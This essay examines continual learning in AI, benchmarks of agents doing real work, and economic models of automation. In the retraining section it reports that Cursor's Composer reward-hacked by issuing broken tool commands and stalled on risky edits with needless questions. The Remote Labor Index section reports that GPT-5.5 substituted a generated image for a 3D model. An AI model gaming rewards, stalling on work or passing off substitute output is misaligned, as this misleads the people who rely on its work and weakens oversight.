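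Suppose the model learns the old pump first. Training moves θ to 1 and leaves φ at 0. When the new pump arrives, engineers train the model only on that. The new loss has the same slope with respect to θ and φ, so gradient descent lowers both equally until they add up to −1, at θ = 0 and φ = −1. The model can now operate the new pump, but its loss on the old one has risen from 0 to 1.

| Training | θ | φ | Loss on old pump | Loss on new pump |
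|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pump only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Then the new pump alone | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Then the new pump, with old examples mixed in | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Then the new pump, with θ held at 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The model had enough capacity for both skills, but it lost the old one because nothing in the new loss kept θ near its old value. In a network with billions of parameters, almost every skill relies on parameters that other skills also use, and the damage can be severe. Researchers have called it catastrophic forgetting since the late 1980s.

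### Longer context

The simplest remedy is to keep the whole history of the work in the model's input, without changing its parameters. The agent on the ward would read the transcript of its work since its first day, including every correction, and learn from it as it does from examples in a prompt.

An agent that reads and writes 50,000 tokens per shift accumulates a transcript of 6 million tokens over 120 shifts. In a standard transformer, each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so the total computation grows roughly with the square of the transcript's length. Developers therefore use compaction, in which a model replaces the older part of a conversation with something shorter. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex, both do this automatically. Compaction can remove a detail that the agent later needs.

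### Notes and retrieval

An agent can also write notes for itself, or store memories in a database and look up those that seem relevant. The notes take few resources to store, and a person can read and correct them. But the agent has to decide what is worth recording before it knows what it will need.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such systems improve with experience. It contains six sequences of related tasks, such as repairing one codebase, forecasting furniture sales and playing poker against an opponent with exploitable habits. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns a higher reward for using fewer. An agent that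 works out the conventions early should need far fewer queries later. Halfway through, the table names and formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

A strong model could score well on these tasks without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues also ran each system with its memory wiped between tasks. They define the gain as

gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀),

where r₁ is the average reward with memory, r₀ is the average without it, and r_max is the highest possible. A system that goes from 0.4 to 0.55 when the maximum is 1 has a gain of 25 per cent.

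The table comes from the leaderboard of Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* as of late November 2026. In the score column, 0 is the performance of GPT-5.4 without memory and 100 is that of a perfect system.

| Memory | Model | Score | Gain (per cent) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.6 | 24.1 | $30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 18.9 | 18.9 | $18 |
| Retrieved memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 14.8 | 22.4 | $18 |
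| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 18.2 | $32 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 10.4 | 15.6 | $14 |
| Playbook (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 7.7 | $63 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats purpose-built memory. That is true of the scores, but with GPT-5.4 the retrieval system started lower and improved more than the full history did.

All the gains are modest. Agents often kept wrong assumptions they had made early, even after feedback that their answers were wrong, and they gave too much weight to the most recent tasks. An agent that assumes at the start that all prices are in dollars may still misread electronics prices on its thirtieth question. More memory won't fix this, because the agent already has the evidence and doesn't use it.

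The results are hard to apply to late 2026 because the leaderboard lists no model newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and because there are no human scores yet. Without human scores, nobody can tell whether a person would capture 30 or 90 per cent of the possible improvement.

### Frequent retraining

Developers can also train a model on records of its use and release a new version. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI agents, does this unusually fast. It turns programmers' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and produces a new version every five hours. In Cursor's tests, which daily.dev summarises, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often and complaints in follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Cursor got better results from an earlier project of the same kind, on its model for suggesting the next few lines of code. The new version made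 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher.

This is reinforcement learning on real work, so it needs no simulated users, but it is open to reward hacking. Composer at one point learned to issue broken tool commands because doing so avoided a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking unnecessary questions.

Cursor's method depends on billions of tokens of feedback from people doing similar work. A programmer accepts or deletes a suggestion within seconds. A hospital ward with one new pump produces very little feedback, and harm to a patient from a mistake may not show for days. A single model shared by all customers also can't adopt one customer's habits when another's are the opposite.

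Developers also have to deal with forgetting when they retrain a model. The standard method, replay, mixes stored examples of old tasks into the new training data, and in the two-parameter example it finds the perfect settings. If developers can't keep the old data, they can use a second model to generate substitutes, a variation that AgentWiki lists as generative replay.

Factories often can't keep all the data they would need to retrain a model. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied machines at Bosch that had to handle 25 product configurations introduced over five years. The machines generate too much sensor data to store it all and retrain repeatedly, but a model updated only on the newest configuration may get worse at predicting failures on older ones still in production. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40 per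 cent compared with alternatives that included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. However, the model did one task throughout, which is closer to a nurse learning to use a new pump than to a nurse moving to the pharmacy.

### Penalties on changing important parameters

In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed protecting the parameters that an old task relies on. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, trains on the new task B with the loss

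L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task suffers when that parameter moves, and λ sets the strength of the protection. Nobody has to keep the old data, only the old values and their importance.

In the pump example, φ has no effect on the old pump, so its importance is zero and it can move freely. The penalty keeps θ at 1, and training reaches φ = −2 with zero loss on both pumps. The method works this well here because the old loss is an exact parabola, which the penalty reproduces. In a real network, a parabola approximates the old loss well only near the old parameter values. Each further task also adds penalties, until few parameters are free to change. DeepMind's network learned ten Atari games in sequence this way but did not play them as well as ten separate networks.

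### Add-on modules

A safer method is to freeze the original parameters and train a small set of new ones for each new task, such as a pair of thin matrices that correct each layer. In the example, this means holding θ at 1 and training only φ. Switching off this added module restores the original model exactly, so the old skills can't be lost. A hospital and each of its wards could have their own modules.

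The system then has to select a module for each task, and a wrong choice can be as bad as sending a question to the wrong specialist. The other modules also can't use what one module has learned about pumps. Each module still needs training examples and a loss, so the ward has to supply roughly what fine-tuning would have required.

### Newer methods

Several groups have looked for ways to let a model update itself. A standard transformer's internal activity changes with every token, but its parameters stay fixed after training. *Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, proposes updating parameters at rates between these two extremes. Some blocks of parameters update after a short stretch of text and others only after a long one, so that the fast blocks can store recent information while the slow blocks keep older knowledge. The published tests used models of around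 a billion parameters on standard language tasks, which are very different from learning on a ward for six months.

In the same year, researchers at MIT built SEAL, a model that writes its own training material. Given a new passage, it writes out the passage's implications and trains on them. Reinforcement learning trains it to write the text that most improves its later answers. It correctly answered 47 per cent of questions about passages it could no longer see, compared with 33.5 per cent after training on the passages themselves. But when it took in one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones still got worse.

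In test-time training, the model makes variations on the examples in each new problem, trains on them briefly, answers, and usually returns to its original parameters, which avoids forgetting. The method did well on the ARC-AGI tests, in which the solver must work out the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it reached 53.5 per cent on the first version in 2024. A year later, a team from NVIDIA won the competition on the harder second version with 24 per cent, using test-time training and a model of 4 billion parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public had solved each task in that version without training.

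### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet, the computer scientist who created the ARC tests, argued in 2019 that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can produce it by giving a program enough practice games or built-in knowledge. Such a program can become excellent at Go and remain unable to learn draughts. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

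The third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, has 135 simple games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions and no statement of the goal. They press keys or click on cells, see what changes, and have to work out both the rules and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what earlier ones taught. A player who takes a actions to finish a level gets a score of about

(h / a)²,

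where h is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If people needed 10 actions and a model needs 100, it scores 1 per cent. In practice the test stops a model after five times the human number, which would earn 4 per cent for the level.

When the test appeared in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent, while the foundation reported that people could solve 100 per cent of the games. The gap was smaller than these figures suggest. Later levels count for more, so a model that finished only the first level of a five-level game, at the slowest permitted pace, would score about 0.3 per cent for that game. The human figure means only that at least two people finished each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* covers 458 participants, who each had one attempt at any game. In the 25 games it published, 145 of 342 attempts succeeded,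 or 42 per cent. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved another. A forum commenter, momom2, objected that a baseline drawn only from successful players guarantees people a high score. The objection is fair, but it mattered less once models started to beat the baseline.

That took less than six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. By November, its *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. Some other models remained far behind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.81 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

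### What Astra had to remember

ARC Prize tested Astra with two kinds of memory. In one, the model carried forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, it kept its earlier reasoning from turn to turn, and OpenAI's software compacted long histories. The columns give scores in per cent and the total cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Own notes | Cost | Kept reasoning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
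| None | 35.2 | $49,791 | 96.7 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5 | $38,166 | 98.0 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 |

The way Astra retained information affected its performance more than its reasoning effort did. Its notes were good by the standards of earlier models, and it invented a compact algebraic shorthand in which, for example, "extend8 to3" recorded a planned change to a mechanism of a certain colour. But Astra did far worse with those notes at its highest effort than it did with its reasoning preserved and no extra effort. This supports Asawa and colleagues' finding that a notepad loses too much information, and suggests that better handling of context can recover most of what is lost, at least over the length of a game.

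The result also undermines an argument in *35 Thoughts*. According to the essay, models that could learn new ideas from a few examples in their context should be able to solve ARC puzzles, and in August 2025 they mostly couldn't. Models can now solve these puzzles, including ones that require them to find the goal themselves.

It remains unclear how much of this is learning from scratch. The foundation suspects that developers trained models on very large numbers of puzzles resembling the first two tests. Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' standard numbering of colours in its reasoning, although its prompt never mentioned that numbering. Practice on thousands of invented games could similarly help models with the third test, although its private games were deliberately made different from the public ones. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model a genuine advance but regrets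 that outsiders know so little about how it works. His key question is how robustly it can model new situations, and he expects it to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

Counting actions also leaves out how much each game costs. At maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, Astra cost about $315 per game, while the foundation paid people about $13 per attempt. That gap will probably shrink as prices fall. A more basic limit for a hospital is that each game starts afresh. The test measures how quickly a model learns in an hour or so, but doesn't require it to retain what it learned for the next game or the next month.

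### Whether lasting learning is necessary

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum essay, reports that continual learning often tops researchers' lists of what is still missing for AGI. Its absence was also Dwarkesh Patel's first reason for expecting AGI later than many people at the leading laboratories do. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, Sam Altman similarly said that AGI would come with continuous learning.

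The case for this view starts with what people learn while doing a task. *35 Thoughts* gives the example of a programmer who adds one feature to a large program and then understands the whole program slightly better. Twenty such insights may lead to a new design. If a separate agent does each piece and then loses its memory, no agent has all twenty. Someone who has worked on a hospital ward for a year has likewise learned many things that aren't in any manual.

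The opposing argument is that models can write most of these things down, and that written lessons are easier to share than remembered ones. Once one copy of a model has recorded that the new pump gives a false alarm when its battery is low, a thousand copies can use the note within a minute, while a thousand nurses would each have to find out for themselves. Retraining can cover changes that affect everybody, such as a new pump bought by hospitals nationwide. Continual learning would then be needed only for knowledge that is specific to one place and too large or too hard to put into words.

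How much is left depends on the job. The pump is an easy case, because its manual fits in a prompt, and a model that can work out the rules of an unexplained game can probably follow a manual. Patel's biologist is a harder case. She could put labelled slides of her macrophages into every prompt, and this might work if the model's vision were good enough, but the best models still make most of their errors in vision. Notes can't teach a robot to insert a cannula. If the robot is clumsy with one patient's veins, it needs practice that changes its parameters.

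The lack of continual learning therefore seems to be a bigger gap for manual and perceptual work than for office work. Even for office work, the argument from notes holds only if agents use their notes well, but the systems tested on Continual Learning Bench captured less than a quarter of the available improvement. Those models are older than Astra, and testing Astra's successors on the same tasks would do much to settle the question.

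If models do learn lasting skills in thousands of workplaces, someone may want to combine them into one. *35 Thoughts* argues that this probably would not work, because a model that has learned from an accountant will have changed in different ways from one that has learned from a therapist, and each will have learned clients' secrets that must not spread. The first problem may be exaggerated. In one of the reinforcement learning experiments, merging specialists worked about as well as joint training, though those specialists had learned from exercises, not from years of separate work. Protecting the secrets is harder, since nobody can find and delete one client's information in a model's parameters.

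A model that keeps learning is also harder to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that evaluators now examine a fixed model, and that their results hold until the company releases the next one. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a researcher's keynote talk, adds that many alignment methods also assume a fixed model. For a hospital, the fifth requirement therefore conflicts with the sixth. If a robot's model changed every five hours, as Composer's does, it would go through fifty versions in the 250 hours it takes to test one task for rare failures.

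## How much human work current systems can do

Researchers can test each of the six requirements separately, but employers mainly want to know whether a system can finish the work. Several groups now measure this directly by giving AI agents jobs that people are paid to do and judging the results by professional standards. The best scores vary from 12 to more than 75 per cent, largely because the groups sampled different work and marked it differently.

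### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. Each consists of a client's brief, any files the client supplied, and a professional's finished work. The projects include product models, architectural plans, animated adverts, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours, and the median price was $200.

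An agent gets a project's brief and files and must submit finished work. Three people compare this work with the professional's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues had tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

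The table combines their results with those in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Agent | Automation rate (per cent) | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, the best in October 2025 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3 | 20 |
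| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8 | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21 | about 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3 | about 99 |

The sample is small. If the projects were a random draw from a larger pool, the true rate for Fable 5.2 could be from about 35 to 48 per cent. Even the low end is far above any rate from earlier in the year.

In 2025, the agents' failures were often crude. Evaluators found poor quality in 46 per cent of their work and missing parts in 36 per cent. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. By the time of Fable 5, some failures took expertise to notice. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring convincingly, but a close look at its design showed that the prongs holding the stone were roughly shaped.

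The rise comes partly from better models and partly from the test set-up. For the tests of Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety provided a computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. An employer can use the same set-up, so the gain is real. The budget limit for Fable 5 was $150 per project, not much below the median human price, so even a successful agent might save the client little on many of the cheaper projects.

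The need for human judges also limits how often anyone can run the test. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human judgments of older models, but it passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's work, while people had passed 6.3 per cent. In one architectural project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own crude 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, which agents still do badly.

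### Measurements with other samples

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test OpenAI released in the same month that the Remote Labor Index appeared, gave a very different impression. It covers tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and other experts compared the models' results with a professional's without knowing which was which. They judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional's just under half the time. OpenAI reported about 71 per cent for GPT-5.2 that December, but gave no figure for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes.

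A model could therefore come close to experts on GDPval while the best agent failed 97.5 per cent of freelance projects. GDPval's tasks are mostly documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which suit a language model. A freelance project may require a consistent set of drawings, renders and files in several formats, and one bad component can make the whole project unacceptable. Mazeika and colleagues accept that GDPval measures how much models could help professionals, but say it does not measure whether a model can complete a project on its own.

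MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing, tested models on a broader set of tasks in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). The study took more than 3,000 text-based tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations and collected over 17,000 ratings of the models' work from people who do those jobs. For tasks that take a person three or four hours, the estimated success rate rose from about 50 per cent in mid-2024 to about 65 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Success meant work of minimally sufficient quality, which is a lower standard than matching a professional. The study excluded tasks that a model could not do in text.

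Epoch AI instead tested models on a few tasks from its own office. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the work by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 per cent of the items on the marking scheme, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every task if an employee had submitted it. In one experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. Comparing Astra's numbers with the data would not reveal this mistake, because the numbers were correct but Astra had misinterpreted them.

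Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. Newer models did not change the overall verdict. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none met the employee standard.

Two commercial tests show how much the choice of tasks affects the result. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists a score of 75.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5 on tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting that take people several hours. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) covered 11 fields, including finance and law, and the best model scored 12 per cent. They chose fields where they expect the most capable models to earn the most money, and intentionally left out government, real estate and insurance. Neither score estimates how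 much work in finance or law a machine can do, because each depends on how hard the designers made the tasks. Designers have a reason to make tasks hard, since a test on which every model scores 95 per cent is no use for ranking models.

### The ten-domain AGI score

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, proposes scoring AI systems on mental abilities instead of work. It defines AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It uses a standard psychological theory of human abilities to divide cognition into ten domains worth 10 points each, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, vision and speed. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57.

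| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

The separate scores are more useful than the total, because adding them lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. A system with nine perfect domains and no lasting memory would score 90, even if its work required that memory every day. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for storing lasting memories, the ability that continual learning is meant to supply. In the same month, it completed only 1.7 per cent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues trace many of the agents' failures to missing abilities of this kind, especially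 an inability to look at or listen to their own work and correct it.

The score also uses a well-educated adult as its standard, whereas the freelance projects draw on the combined skills of hundreds of specialists. Most well-educated adults would also fail to produce an acceptable animated advert, but that would not mean they lack general intelligence.

### Why a share of projects is not a share of all work

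Fable 5.2's 41.3 per cent applies to a selection of freelance work, not to all human work. Mazeika and colleagues began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, all of which already suit a freelancer hired over the internet. They excluded work with a physical part, such as local photography, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. They also excluded tutoring and other work that involves dealing with a client, and jobs that need a team, such as project management. These and other exclusions left 43 eligible categories, and the finished collection covers 23.

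Each exclusion is reasonable because a fair test needs a fixed brief and a result that someone can inspect. But machines are also easiest to train under these conditions. Almost none of a nurse's work could enter the sample, because it is physical, depends on other people, and may not show clear results for days.

If, for illustration, a tenth of all human work resembled the projects in the index, a system that could do 41.3 per cent of that tenth could do about 4 per cent of all human work. It might also do some of the other nine-tenths, but the index does not measure how much.

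The result also depends on how the projects are weighted. Manus completed 2.5 per cent of them, but these were worth only $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2 per cent. Weighting by hours could give a different figure.

Some features of the test make the agents look worse than they are. A project that is nine-tenths finished counts as a failure, though a professional might finish the rest in an hour. The agent also can't ask the client to clarify an ambiguous sentence in the brief, as a freelancer normally would.

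A fixed sample of projects also becomes less representative as the work clients commission changes. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, found that demand for freelance services is shifting and that clients are combining tasks in new ways. Projects that involve AI have larger budgets and take more hours. If clients stop paying for the projects an agent can do and commission more complicated ones, the agent's score on the old sample will overstate how much of the new work it can do.

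### Whether gains come in many fields at once

If one method is behind the progress, new models should improve at many kinds of work at the same time. If the progress comes from separate efforts, each field should advance when somebody works on it.

Recent gains have been broad. The number of freelance projects completed rose by about 60 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, which would be hard to achieve by improving in a single field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as the best yet at operating a computer, software engineering, science and professional work. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that one of the two new Claude models had the top result on 13 of the 15 lines in Anthropic's comparison, which runs from programming to protein design. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. MIT FutureTech found much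 more evidence for a steady rise across many tasks than for sudden surges in small groups of tasks.

The strongest model overall can still trail another model at particular kinds of work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 170 in maths and 164 in software on Epoch's scales. Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software, but Astra led overall by 166 to 164. On Mercor's professional tasks, the cheaper Sonnet 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 by about 7 points, although the margins of error overlap.

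Broad progress also has two possible explanations. General ability may have improved, benefiting every field, or the laboratories may have bought training environments in dozens of fields in the same year, so that the model improved in each through practice. Scores would rise together in either case. A better test would be progress in a field for which nobody had bought or built training environments. The Remote Labor Index comes fairly close, because 230 of its projects are private, but a developer can still train a model on other logos and floor plans.

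Epoch's results suggest that practice matters a good deal. The models did better on clearly defined work like programming and data analysis, and worse on work that required judgement or inferring a style from examples. When Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's graphics, it still crammed too much into one chart, while a designer drew a clean one. The stronger results are in areas where developers can most easily check an answer. This pattern fits a single training method that works across many fields but best where feedback is reliable. It fits less well with a general ability that improves every skill equally.

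### Why the last tasks matter

Suppose that, to discharge a patient, staff spend 90 minutes on notes, forms and bookings and 10 minutes explaining the medicines. If a machine does the paperwork instantly, the discharge takes 10 minutes of staff time instead of 100, which is ten times as fast. Making the machine more powerful won't reduce the time further.

In general, if a share f of the work takes no time at all and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

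1 / (1 − f).

Computer engineers know this as a form of Amdahl's law.

| Share of the time automated (per cent) | Maximum gain in speed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 2 times |
| 90 | 10 times |
| 99 | 100 times |
| 99.9 | 1,000 times |

Automating the first 90 per cent of a job makes it ten times as fast, and automating the next 9 per cent makes it ten times as fast again. Automating the last few tasks therefore speeds up the job far more than their share of the working day suggests, provided the others are already automated.

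The formula assumes that nobody has to check the machine's work. If checking takes a fraction k of the time the work used to take, the gain falls to

1 / (1 − f + kf).

With k at 5 per cent, automating 99 per cent of the work makes it about 17 times as fast instead of 100, and even automating all of it makes it only 20 times as fast. At that point, making the system dependable enough that people could stop checking would be more useful than automating another task.

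Evaluators of freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index needed 11.4 minutes on average to judge a project, which is under 2 per cent of the median time to do one. By a rough estimate, if a client always tried Fable 5.2 first and hired a professional whenever it failed, people would still have to do 58.7 per cent of the projects in full. Including checking, total human time would fall by about 40 per cent, and the work would go about 1.7 times as fast. The evaluators had an advantage over a real client, because they could compare the agent's work with a finished professional version.

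### Korinek and Suh's model

The economists Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, extend this reasoning to wages and the whole economy. They divide all work into very small tasks and arrange them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computation a machine needs. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little. Walking over uneven ground takes a lot, although people find it easy. At any time there is a threshold, I, and machines can do every task below it. The amount of task i that gets done is

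y(i) = k(i) + ℓ(i) if i is below I, and y(i) = ℓ(i) otherwise,

where k(i) is the capital used on the task, such as computers, and ℓ(i) is the labour. Total output is

Y = A [∫ y(i)^((σ−1)/σ) dΦ(i)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Φ describes how tasks are distributed by complexity and A is overall productivity. The important assumption is that σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another, is below 1. A hospital with unlimited paperwork and nobody to insert a cannula can't treat many patients.

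The table shows the wage calculation for a simple case, with σ = 0.5, A = 1 and one unit of labour. The columns compare an economy with 9 units of capital to one with 99.

| Tasks automated (per cent) | Wage with 9 units of capital | Wage with 99 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 70 | 4.3 | 10.0 |
| 80 | 3.2 | 18.5 |
| 90 | 1.0 | 30.3 |
| 99 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

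Automation raises wages at first, because machines do some tasks cheaply and people become the scarce input to the rest. Wages then fall when too many workers compete for the remaining tasks. The fall comes later when there is more capital, because more machinery depends on each task that still needs a person. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Once machines can do every task, no amount of capital can keep wages up, because a worker is worth only as much as the machine that could replace them.

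Whether that day arrives depends on the most complex tasks. There may be a limit to how complex human tasks can be, because the brain has finite computing power, and a rising threshold would eventually pass that limit. If there is no limit and enough very complex tasks remain, wages can rise for ever. Korinek and Suh add that a society might choose to keep some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges, and that enough of these would also keep wages up.

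The model is clear about what follows from full automation but less convincing about the order in which tasks would be automated. It assumes that computation is the obstacle. Calming a frightened patient may not need much more computation than writing a letter, but developers have no good way to score it, so it could take much longer to automate. The Center for AI Safety's results on the Remote Labor Index also count against any simple scale based on human effort. AI systems did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They could do hours' worth of digital art or programming in minutes, but couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person does quickly.

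The last tasks to be automated are hard to identify in advance. They may be short, ordinary tasks scattered through almost every job. If so, a company could automate most of its work and still need people in nearly all of its departments.

### Forecasts of "all tasks" and "all occupations"

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions were about what would be possible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent chance.

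| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

If an occupation is only a set of tasks, the two dates should be about the same. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two questions, so no one had to give both answers. But chance would not produce a 69-year gap between the groups, so the wording must have changed what people imagined.

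These forecasts are now old, and they were never precise. In a single year, the date for tasks moved 13 years closer and the date for occupations moved 48 years closer. Individuals close to the work have forecast much shorter timelines. Korinek and Suh based their two AGI scenarios on a May 2023 estimate of 5 to 20 years by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Legg's forecast is shorter still, with an even chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, but it covers only cognitive abilities. In February 2026 Epoch's Anson Ho tested AI on his own tasks, and it failed them all. He predicted that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade. His forecast is easier to check than the others because it concerns specific tasks that someone can rerun.

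The gap in the surveys may simply mean that people answer abstract questions carelessly. Or "every task" may make people think of things they can easily list, such as writing a report or reading a scan, while "every occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or a head teacher at work. Such lists can leave out a lot. For example, the official American catalogue describes part of an economist's job in one line, as teaching the theories and methods of economics. Korinek and Suh break this down into planning the course, preparing slides, answering questions, reading students' faces, adjusting the lesson and keeping track of the plan throughout.

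If a list of a job's tasks is complete, a machine that can do every task on it can also do the job, so the date for doing all the tasks and the date for doing the job should be the same. Most lists are far from complete and leave out the work that connects one task to the next.
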